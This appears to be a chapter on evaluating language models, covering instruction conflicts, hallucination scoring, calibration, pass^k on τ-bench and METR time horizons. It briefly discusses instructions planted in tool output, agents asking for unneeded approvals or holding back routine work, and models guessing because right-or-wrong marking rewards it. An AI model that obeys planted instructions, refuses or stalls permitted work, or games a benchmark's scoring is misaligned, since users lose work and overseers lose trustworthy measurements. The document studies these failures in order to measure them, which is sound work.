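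Other models don't necessarily behave this way. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes a test of eight models on conflicts between system and user messages. The conflicts were about format, vocabulary and style, so that programs could check the responses. Some models favoured the system message, some favoured the user message, and for others, which message an instruction appeared in had no clear effect. To detect that last pattern, testers should run each conflict twice, with the instructions swapped the second time. Otherwise, a model that always follows the easier instruction will seem to favour the system message whenever that message contains the easier one.

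*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that performance on IHEval, an earlier benchmark, dropped sharply when instructions conflicted, and that stating the order of priority in the prompt helped little.

Web pages and files that an agent opens may also contain instructions from strangers that conflict with the ones it was given. IH-Benchmark includes such conflicts among its 2,336 scenarios. Across 37 model variants, how strongly a model favored system messages over user messages did not predict how well it resisted conflicting instructions in tool output, so the two have to be measured separately.

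### The letter and the intention

A person might well have accepted "Sea-light" in the poem. Whether a grader should accept it depends on whether following an instruction means complying with its wording or with its evident intent.

A model can score higher on an instruction-following benchmark while its users have to spell out more of what they want. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (2025) reported an IFEval score of 87.4% for GPT-4.1, against 81.0% for GPT-4o. It also passed on a warning from early testers that GPT-4.1 "can be more literal", and advised developers to be explicit and specific.

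For example, suppose the shop owner asks a model to remove the word "new" from the catalogue, and one entry describes a saddle with wool from New Zealand. The owner almost certainly wants to keep "New Zealand" and would be annoyed to read "wool from Zealand", but a program that searches for the forbidden word would fail a response that kept the name and pass one that changed it. The tester has to decide which reading of the instruction counts before grading.

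When a model follows instructions literally, developers can predict what it will do from the prompt alone. It also leaves decisions to the user, whereas a model that acts on its own idea of what the user wants may be wrong. But people leave a lot unsaid. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A list of beginner's vocabulary would be useless to this user, even though it would meet the request as worded.

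To avoid rewarding such answers, Mehta and colleagues have rubric writers restate what the user wants, and why, before writing any criteria. The score then depends on the writer's guess about what an imaginary user wants. AdvancedIF reduces this guesswork by having the same person write the prompt and its rubric, so the rubric writer at least knows what the request meant.

OpenAI has tried to combine the two positions. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), it wrote that models should go beyond the specific instructions they receive and understand people's intentions and values. Under the new Spec, instructions are usually the clearest signal of what people value, but not the only one. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context as evidence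 of what someone intends.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a criticism of two extremes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not foresee, and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. Mowshowitz approves of the longer discussion of letter and spirit but complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't help with difficult cases. A test item would have the same fault if the literal and intended readings called for the same response, because the response wouldn't show which reading the model followed.

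### When a question is the right answer

A model that can't tell which reading of an instruction is right may ask the user. Most benchmarks don't account for this. He et al. told their writers to avoid prompts with ambiguous intentions, and a response to the hiking request that only asked a question would fail nearly every criterion.

An evaluation should count a clarifying question as a success when the possible readings lead to clearly different results, the context doesn't settle which one is right, and a wrong guess would do more harm than the interruption. The New Zealand case doesn't qualify, because nobody would want the other reading. A request to "delete the old orders" does qualify if the owner has never said how old and the deletion is permanent. The Spec has a related case in which the instruction is clear but the user may regret it, such as sending an angry email. The model can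 raise the concern, but it should not act as if the user has already decided against sending the email just because it predicts they will regret it.

An agent can also fail by asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for cases where agents ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. Such an agent would score well on a test that gave credit for every question.

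One solution is to write prompts in pairs. One version leaves out a fact that the model needs, such as the age of the orders to delete, and the other includes it. Asking a question counts as a pass on the incomplete version and a failure on the complete one. A model that always asks, or one that never does, would then pass only one prompt in each pair.

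## Factual errors and stated confidence

When a model doesn't know a fact a user asks for, the best response is usually to say so, which testers call abstaining. A test of factual reliability therefore has at least three outcomes: right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Dividing each by the number of questions gives the accuracy, the error rate and the abstention rate, which add up to 100% if there are no other outcomes.

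Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they abstain instead of giving false information. On the benchmark *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both showed knowledge of the subject in 38.8% of the questions. On the remaining questions, Llama gave false information about half the time and abstained about half the time, while Gemma almost never abstained.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. It may contradict the user's request, as when the story about Ruth's lamp said forty hours instead of thirty, or it may contradict the outside world. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier mathematical framework by Kalai and Vempala defines hallucination without reference to truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia,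 even if the statement is true. Tests of factual accuracy count a statement as a hallucination only if it is false.

### What the rate is a share of

A hallucination rate is a number of falsehoods divided by something, and testers divide by different things. Here are invented results for two models on the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 15 |
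| Abstentions | 10 | 65 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 30% | 15% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted answers | 33% | 43% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 19% |

Model B has the lower error rate per question but the higher error rate per attempted answer. A company that publishes every answer the model gives needs the rate per attempted answer, because it is the chance that a published answer is false. Someone who wants as few false entries as possible in a list of 100, and can fill in the unanswered ones by hand, needs the rate per question.

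The last rate in the table measures how often a model answers wrongly, rather than abstaining, when it can't give the right answer. This rate can rise even when a model improves. If Model A learned the ten facts on which it now abstains, it would have 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and the rate would rise from 75% to 100% with no new errors.

Long responses contain many claims, so testers report either the share of claims that are false or the share of responses with at least one false claim. These two figures can differ widely. If 1% of claims are false and the errors are independent, about a third of responses with 40 claims contain at least one false claim. The rate per claim also falls when a model pads its response with safe statements. For example, if a response has five false claims among 100, adding 100 true ones lowers the rate from 5% to 2.5%.

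### GPT-5 on long and short answers

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and advertised about 80% fewer factual errors than its earlier model o3. The figures in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) come from two sets of prompts. LongFact asks for detailed responses about broad concepts or about specific objects, such as people and places. FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. The models worked without web search. This is the share of their claims that a grader marked as false:

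| Prompts | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.0% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.2% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| FActScore | 2.8% | 23.5% | 6.7% |

The advertised drop is accurate as a comparison with o3. But GPT-4.1, released earlier that year, scored about as well as GPT-5 on LongFact, so a developer switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 could expect improvement only on the biographies. OpenAI had a reason to choose o3, since both o3 and this version of GPT-5 reason before they answer and GPT-4.1 doesn't.

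According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the grader was o3 itself, which listed the claims in each response and then checked them on the web in batches of ten. o3 therefore also graded its own responses, and if it was lenient with them, the true drop was larger.

The system card also reports much higher hallucination rates on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. Without web search, gpt-5-main, the fast version that answers most questions in ChatGPT, had a rate of 47%. The long-form figures are for the version that reasons first, but that version still had a rate of 40% on SimpleQA, so most of the gap must come from the test.

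This is probably because a model writing a biography can leave out a date it doesn't know, while a short factual question may ask for exactly that date. The biography also contains easy claims, which lower the error rate.

The system card doesn't say whether the SimpleQA hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of attempted answers. The difference is large for the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini, which had an accuracy of 22% and a hallucination rate of 26%. If the 26% is a share of all questions, the model abstained on 52% of them. If it is a share of attempted answers, the model was wrong on only about 8% of all questions and abstained on about 70%.

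OpenAI also tested GPT-5 with web access on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The share of claims that contained an error was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and the share of responses with at least one major error was 44% lower, so the size of the reported improvement depends on which measure is used. To check the model judge behind these figures, OpenAI had people assess the same claims, and they agreed with the judge on 75% of them. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the judge tended to catch errors that the people had missed. This finding favors the judge, but it also means that the human ratings weren't a dependable standard.

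### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Kalai and three colleagues (three of the four worked at OpenAI) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They argue that models present guesses as fact partly because of how testers score their answers.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns none. Guessing always gives a higher expected score, even when the question is a person's birthday and a random date is right about once in 365 times. If two models have the same knowledge, but one says "I don't know" when it is unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses will get the higher score. Developers who select models by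 such scores will therefore tend to choose models that guess.

Subtracting points for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*), so with a penalty of one point, a model should abstain whenever its confidence is below 50%. A tester who wants models to answer only above a confidence of *t* can rearrange the formula to get the penalty:

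*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.

The penalty can change which model ranks higher. The two invented models score 60 and 20 with no penalty, and 30 and 5 with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 3, they score −30 and −25, which puts the cautious Model B ahead.

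Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the confidence threshold for answering in the prompt. A model can then adjust to the threshold, so a single model could be the best at every threshold. If the prompt omits it, models that guess more often score best when the penalty for errors is small, while models that abstain more often score best when it is large, and developers are unlikely to agree on which penalty is right.

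They also want this change in the benchmarks that everyone already uses, because a few special tests of hallucination can't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked responses as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The list is a little unfair, since one of the nine is IFEval, which asks models to follow instructions such as writing a rap about babies, and "I don't know" isn't a sensible reply to that kind of request.

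### A test that penalises wrong answers

The most prominent test of this kind in 2026 comes from Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An agent based on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources. The tested models have no tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A model judge then classifies each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

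The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. As Jackson and colleagues concede, a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth.

They also report a hallucination rate, defined as the share of incorrect responses among all questions that the model didn't answer correctly. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions and Haiku to about 22%. Haiku declined to answer far more often, but the answers it did give were about as likely to be wrong. Excluding partially correct answers, 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared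 with 56% of GPT-5's.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy or were already public. Claude Opus 5.5 led with an index of 48, which a model could get by answering 70% of questions correctly and 22% incorrectly. Models score about 2 points lower on average on the new version than on the old, so easier questions don't explain the rise. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google's new model first on the test.

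The result also counts towards the company's general ranking of models, so developers now have some reason to discourage guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on the 3,000 questions of version 1.1 makes up 10% of the overall index, and avoiding hallucinations makes up another 5%. With these weights, a model that refused every question would earn 5 of the 15 available points, the same as a model that answered every question and got half of them right.

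Artificial Analysis has also partly adapted an existing exam. Another of its tests uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised, and adds an option to decline to answer.

### Is the marking really to blame?

The mathematical proof that an ideal test-taker would guess under right-or-wrong marking doesn't establish that such marking is why actual models guess. Developers have all faced much the same leaderboards, yet *Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, listed hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Something other than the usual marking must explain a difference that large, perhaps how much each developer worked on the problem.

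Telling a model to abstain when unsure doesn't always work either. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for one person despite such an instruction. But neither that prompt nor the one in AA-Omniscience stated an exact penalty, so these cases don't test the proposal. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models adjust to a stated threshold.

Models may also abstain too much. On *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. To count unnecessary abstentions, a tester needs both questions that a model should answer and questions that it should decline, much like the paired prompts for clarifying questions. *Know2Guess* (2026) reports results for the two groups separately. Qwen3-8B abstained on every question it should have declined, but also on 36% of the others. Qwen3.5-9B was better balanced, abstaining on 92% of the questions it should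 have declined and 6% of the others.

A response counted as an abstention can still contain false information, which a grader will miss by checking only whether the model abstained. For *PhantomBench* (2026), researchers asked models about things that don't exist, then read 64 of the responses that had counted as abstentions and found false information in 11. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, for example, Mistral 7B replied that the crash wasn't widely known and then gave a date and an airport for a similar accident.

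Sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is also crude. It treats a wrong birthday and a wrong dose of medicine as equally bad, and a response such as "some time in autumn" doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and call their scheme a "false trichotomy" that still improves on the false dichotomy of right and wrong.

### Scoring the confidence itself

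If a model attaches a confidence to each answer, users can set their own threshold for relying on it. A tester can ask the model for a percentage or, in a multiple-choice test, read the probability the model assigns to the letter it chose. OpenAI used the second method to check GPT-4 before and after post-training. The two methods can give different results, so a report should name the one it used.

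A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The statistician Philip Dawid defined this in 1982 using weather forecasts: of all the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on about 70%. Three measures are common, and testers also use them for agents that predict whether they have completed a task:

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignores its sign, and averages the differences, weighted by the size of the group. Zero is best.
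- **The Brier score** is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zero is best here too.
- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

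Here are three invented models that each answer ten questions and get six right:

| | Confidence and results | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 60% on all ten, 6 right | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Model D | 80% on five, 4 right; 40% on five, 2 right | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Model E | 99% on six, all right; 90% on four, all wrong | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

Model D's ECE is zero because it got four out of five answers right at 80% confidence and two out of five right at 40%. Its squared errors are 0.04 for each of the four right answers at 80%, 0.64 for the wrong one, 0.36 for each of the two right answers at 40% and 0.16 for each of the three wrong ones. They add up to 2.0, an average of 0.20. For the AUROC, the six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the same confidence in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC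 is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

AUROC measures how well a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure. Model C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user who has time to check only four answers choose which ones to check. Model E is badly overconfident, but a user who knows how its confidence relates to its accuracy can discard every answer below 95% and keep only correct ones. ECE also depends on how the tester groups the answers, because in a wide group, overconfidence in some answers can cancel out underconfidence in others.

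The Brier score reflects both qualities and removes the incentive to overstate confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². This is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so a model does best by stating the actual probability that its answer is right.

Kalai and colleagues suggest checking calibration by giving a model the same questions several times with different confidence thresholds, which avoids asking it to state its confidence as a number. If the tester tells the model to answer only when it is more than 75% confident, fewer than a quarter of the answers it gives should be wrong, and with a 90% threshold, fewer than a tenth should be.

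Testers still have to report accuracy alongside these measures, because a model that got all ten questions wrong with 0% confidence in each answer would have a perfect ECE and Brier score.

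## Repeated runs, reworded prompts and faults

Some work needs a model that succeeds every time. A programmer with automatic tests for a piece of code can let a model try five times and keep any version that passes. An airline whose chatbot handles refunds can't do this, because the chatbot gets only one attempt at each customer's request.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

**pass@k** is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and **pass^k** (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. Both are averaged over the tasks in a benchmark, and both equal the average success rate when *k* is 1.

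Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same six and fails the other four. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task on each attempt.

| | Average success | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 8% | 99% |

Agent B has about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of succeeding five times in a row and about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of failing five times in a row. The programmer should therefore choose B and the airline should choose A. A developer could make an erratic model look almost perfect by publishing only pass@5.

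Testers don't know an agent's true success rate on a task, so they have to estimate these figures from a limited number of runs. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimates for that task are:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks. For example, suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight runs and *k* = 2. Eight runs make 28 pairs. Both runs succeeded in 15 of them, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Both runs failed in only one pair, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%.

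Squaring the observed success rate of 75% is simpler and gives 56%, but this method overestimates on average because raising a noisy estimate to a power inflates lucky results more than it deflates unlucky ones. The error grows with *k*. For five attempts, raising 75% to the fifth power gives 24%, while the proper estimate is 11%.

### Customer service with a simulated customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent receives a company's policy and tools for reading and changing a database of customers and orders. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. The benchmark has 115 tasks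 for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order. She prefers whichever option saves more money and wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

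The agent runs at temperature 0, but the customer model runs at temperature 1, so Mei Davis words her request differently in every run. In this benchmark, pass^k therefore mostly measures how well an agent handles different conversations about the same problem.

The best agent in 2024, based on GPT-4o, solved 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. With the same average, an agent like A would have a pass^8 of 61% and one like B would have 2%, so the GPT-4o agent evidently solved some tasks dependably and others only occasionally.

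*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, separates repeatability from average success by dividing pass^k by the average success rate. The result is the chance that, when one run succeeds, the other *k* − 1 runs on that task succeed too. Over five runs, it is 1 for agent A and 0.13 for agent B. For GPT-4o over eight runs, it was at most about 0.4.

A high pass^k doesn't guarantee that an agent follows the company's policy. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the policy, and still pass. When they removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its average score on the shop tasks fell only from 61% to 57%, so common sense was enough for most of them. On the airline tasks, which have stranger rules, it fell from 33% to 11%.

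The program also scores all failures the same. If a task requires a refund and the agent instead transfers the customer to a human employee, this counts as a failure, just as refunding the wrong order would. Pan and colleagues would score some of these transfers differently, because they count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and refers the case to a person. They also hold that a claim of reliability needs an explicit definition of failure.

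Task errors are particularly harmful to a measure of repeated success. An impossible task lowers every agent's maximum score, and a task with more than one reasonable outcome makes a good agent look inconsistent. According to Rabanser and colleagues, an earlier review found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that invalid tasks remain after revisions and that the benchmark's way of combining scores overestimates some models.

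### Twelve measures for 15 models

pass^k covers only whether an agent succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, use twelve metrics to cover the four parts of reliability they take from safety engineering:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Whether the agent uses the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
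| | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in a similar order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and similar quantities vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Wording | Accuracy on reworded requests, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether confidence matches the success rate |
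| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier score | Both of these together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | How serious the violations are when they happen |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

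They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that survived the review and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions, and the researchers then changed the conditions:

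- GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each request, with the typos and abbreviations of real users. A GAIA question about the Eiffel Tower became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)".
- A program injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls with a probability of 20%.
- Another program changed the format of the data, so that a departure at 14:00:00 became one at 2:00 PM and the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber".

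After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o looked through the record for broken rules.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. However, the individual dimensions of reliability changed in different ways.

**Consistency** improved little. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They took similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a task in more ways.

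Most models scored close to the maximum on robustness to faults and changed formats, but they still differed in their sensitivity to rewording. Most of the leading models did about as well with reworded requests on τ-bench, while several did markedly worse with reworded questions on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service request on τ-bench leads to only a few possible actions however the customer words it, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to a different web search, and the error then grows with every step.

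On **predictability**, calibration got noticeably better in newer models, especially Claude models, though even these remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the latest models. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was about as useful as chance for identifying the tasks they had failed, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

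Safety improved too. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and most violations were not severe. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### Do the metrics measure reliability?

Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. One that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks than on its easier ones, probably because they failed the hardest ones every time.

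Giving an agent full marks for consistency when it always fails is defensible if the aim is to separate consistency from ability, but readers need to see the agent's accuracy alongside the score. pass^5 doesn't have this problem, because an agent that always fails scores 0.

Five runs are also too few for this formula. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly. A task with three successes and two failures scores 0.04, and one with four successes and one failure scores 0.36. This agent would average 0.2 by chance alone.

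Rabanser and colleagues' Brier metric (one minus the usual Brier score) depends partly on raw accuracy, although they describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence gets 0.91, while one that is right 50% of the time and always states 50% gets 0.75. Both are perfectly calibrated, and each states the same confidence whether it succeeds or fails, so the difference comes entirely from accuracy. The Brier metric makes up a third of the overall reliability score, so some of the improvement in that overall score may just be improved accuracy.

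The robustness metrics compare two averages, which can match even when the agent solves different tasks. Suppose an agent is tested on ten tasks and solves tasks 1 to 6 in their original wording and tasks 5 to 10 after rewording. Its accuracy is 60% both times, so it gets a perfect 1 for robustness to wording, although rewording changed the result on eight tasks.

Rewordings can also change how hard a task is. The original Eiffel Tower question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the tower stands, so the agent must work out the country and then its capital. One of GPT-4o's rewordings begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and then asks about Paris, which gives the agent both answers. If rewordings like this are common, the scores understate how much wording alone matters.

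The fault test is milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times before returning an error to the agent. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail in 10.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and the agent receives an error in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.105). An agent that makes ten calls per task would encounter no errors in about four in five tasks.

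Most of these faults are also easy to detect, as a timeout is. Only a tenth involve empty, truncated or malformed data, which an agent could mistake for a real answer. High scores on this test therefore don't establish that agents can cope with unreliable tools. Rabanser and colleagues themselves call for tougher tests of changed conditions.

These near-perfect scores affect the main result because they left two of the three robustness metrics almost no room to improve, which limited how far overall reliability could rise. The finding that consistency improved little is more convincing, because consistency scores were low and could have risen a lot.

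### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

Outputs can vary even at temperature zero because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

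A language model performs many such additions for every word, and their order can depend on how the chips schedule their work and how many other requests the server is processing. Usually this changes only the last digits of the probabilities. But if two words are almost equally likely, a tiny change can decide which ranks first, and everything after that word may differ. If the word is part of an agent's search query, the agent may read different web pages.

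Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that any variation would come from sources like these. Six reasoning models in the study don't let users choose a temperature, so they ran at their default settings. Unlike the other models' results, theirs may therefore include variation from ordinary random sampling. Five of the six came out in 2025 or 2026, so the study may understate how much consistency has improved.

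For models that did run at zero, the bias may go the other way. Developers sometimes need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy, and a test at zero then overstates how consistent the model will be in use. Testers should use the same settings as customers if they want to know what customers will experience.

### Two objections to measuring reliability separately

Reliability needs its own tests because agents with equal accuracy can fail in different ways. Developers can debug an agent that always fails the same tasks much more easily than one whose failures change from run to run. Separate tests might be unnecessary for a model that solved every task, since it would be perfectly consistent, and perfectly calibrated if it always stated full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and that researchers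 keep writing harder benchmarks.

The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. At an average success rate of 60%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 8% to 60%. At 90% the range is 59% to 90%, and at 99% it is only 95% to 99%, so measuring consistency separately adds little. But this applies only to tasks and conditions like those in the test. A model that solves every task as originally worded may still fail when a customer rewords it.

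The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable, for example in brainstorming. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can reweight any metric or leave it out. That is reasonable, but it means a single reliability score can't rank models for everyone.

The reliability an agent needs also depends on whether someone checks its output. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that unpredictably fails one task in ten may still be useful to a programmer who reviews its work, but be unacceptable where nobody checks it.

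### Longer tasks and higher success rates

An agent that nearly always completes a five-minute task may rarely complete a five-hour one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures how long a task can be before an agent's success rate falls to a given level. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert takes to complete it, and explains that METR gets most of these times by paying skilled people to do the tasks. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

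Each agent attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%. Both describe how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

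A model's time horizon is much shorter when a higher success rate is required. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, quotes METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The results for OpenAI's earlier model o3 were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes at the same success rates. GPT-5's horizon was therefore about 49% longer than o3's at 50% success and 25% longer at 80%.

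Many businesses would want a success rate of 99%, but METR doesn't report a time horizon for that rate. Measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. GPT-5's two figures give an idea of how short. On METR's type of curve, the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. GPT-5's odds were 4 to 1 at 25 minutes and 1 to 1 at 137 minutes. At the same rate, they would reach 99 to 1, which is a 99% success rate, at about 30 seconds.

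METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow in a similar way, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. But these two trends aren't fully separate evidence, because both come from the same fitted curve, which has only two adjustable numbers (METR, 2026). If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens and can cross 80% at a shorter task length. This lowers the 80% horizon even though the model hasn't got worse at short tasks.

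At its 80% horizon, an agent might complete each task four times in five, or it might always complete four-fifths of the tasks and never complete the others. In practice, agents fall between these extremes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons, the lengths of task that models can complete, have grown substantially since GPT-5. METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. "Can finish" probably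 means about half the time, because METR's best-known figure is the 50% horizon. An airline or a bank would need to know the horizon at a much higher success rate.

The exact lengths are also uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks that long (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added much longer tasks.

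The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

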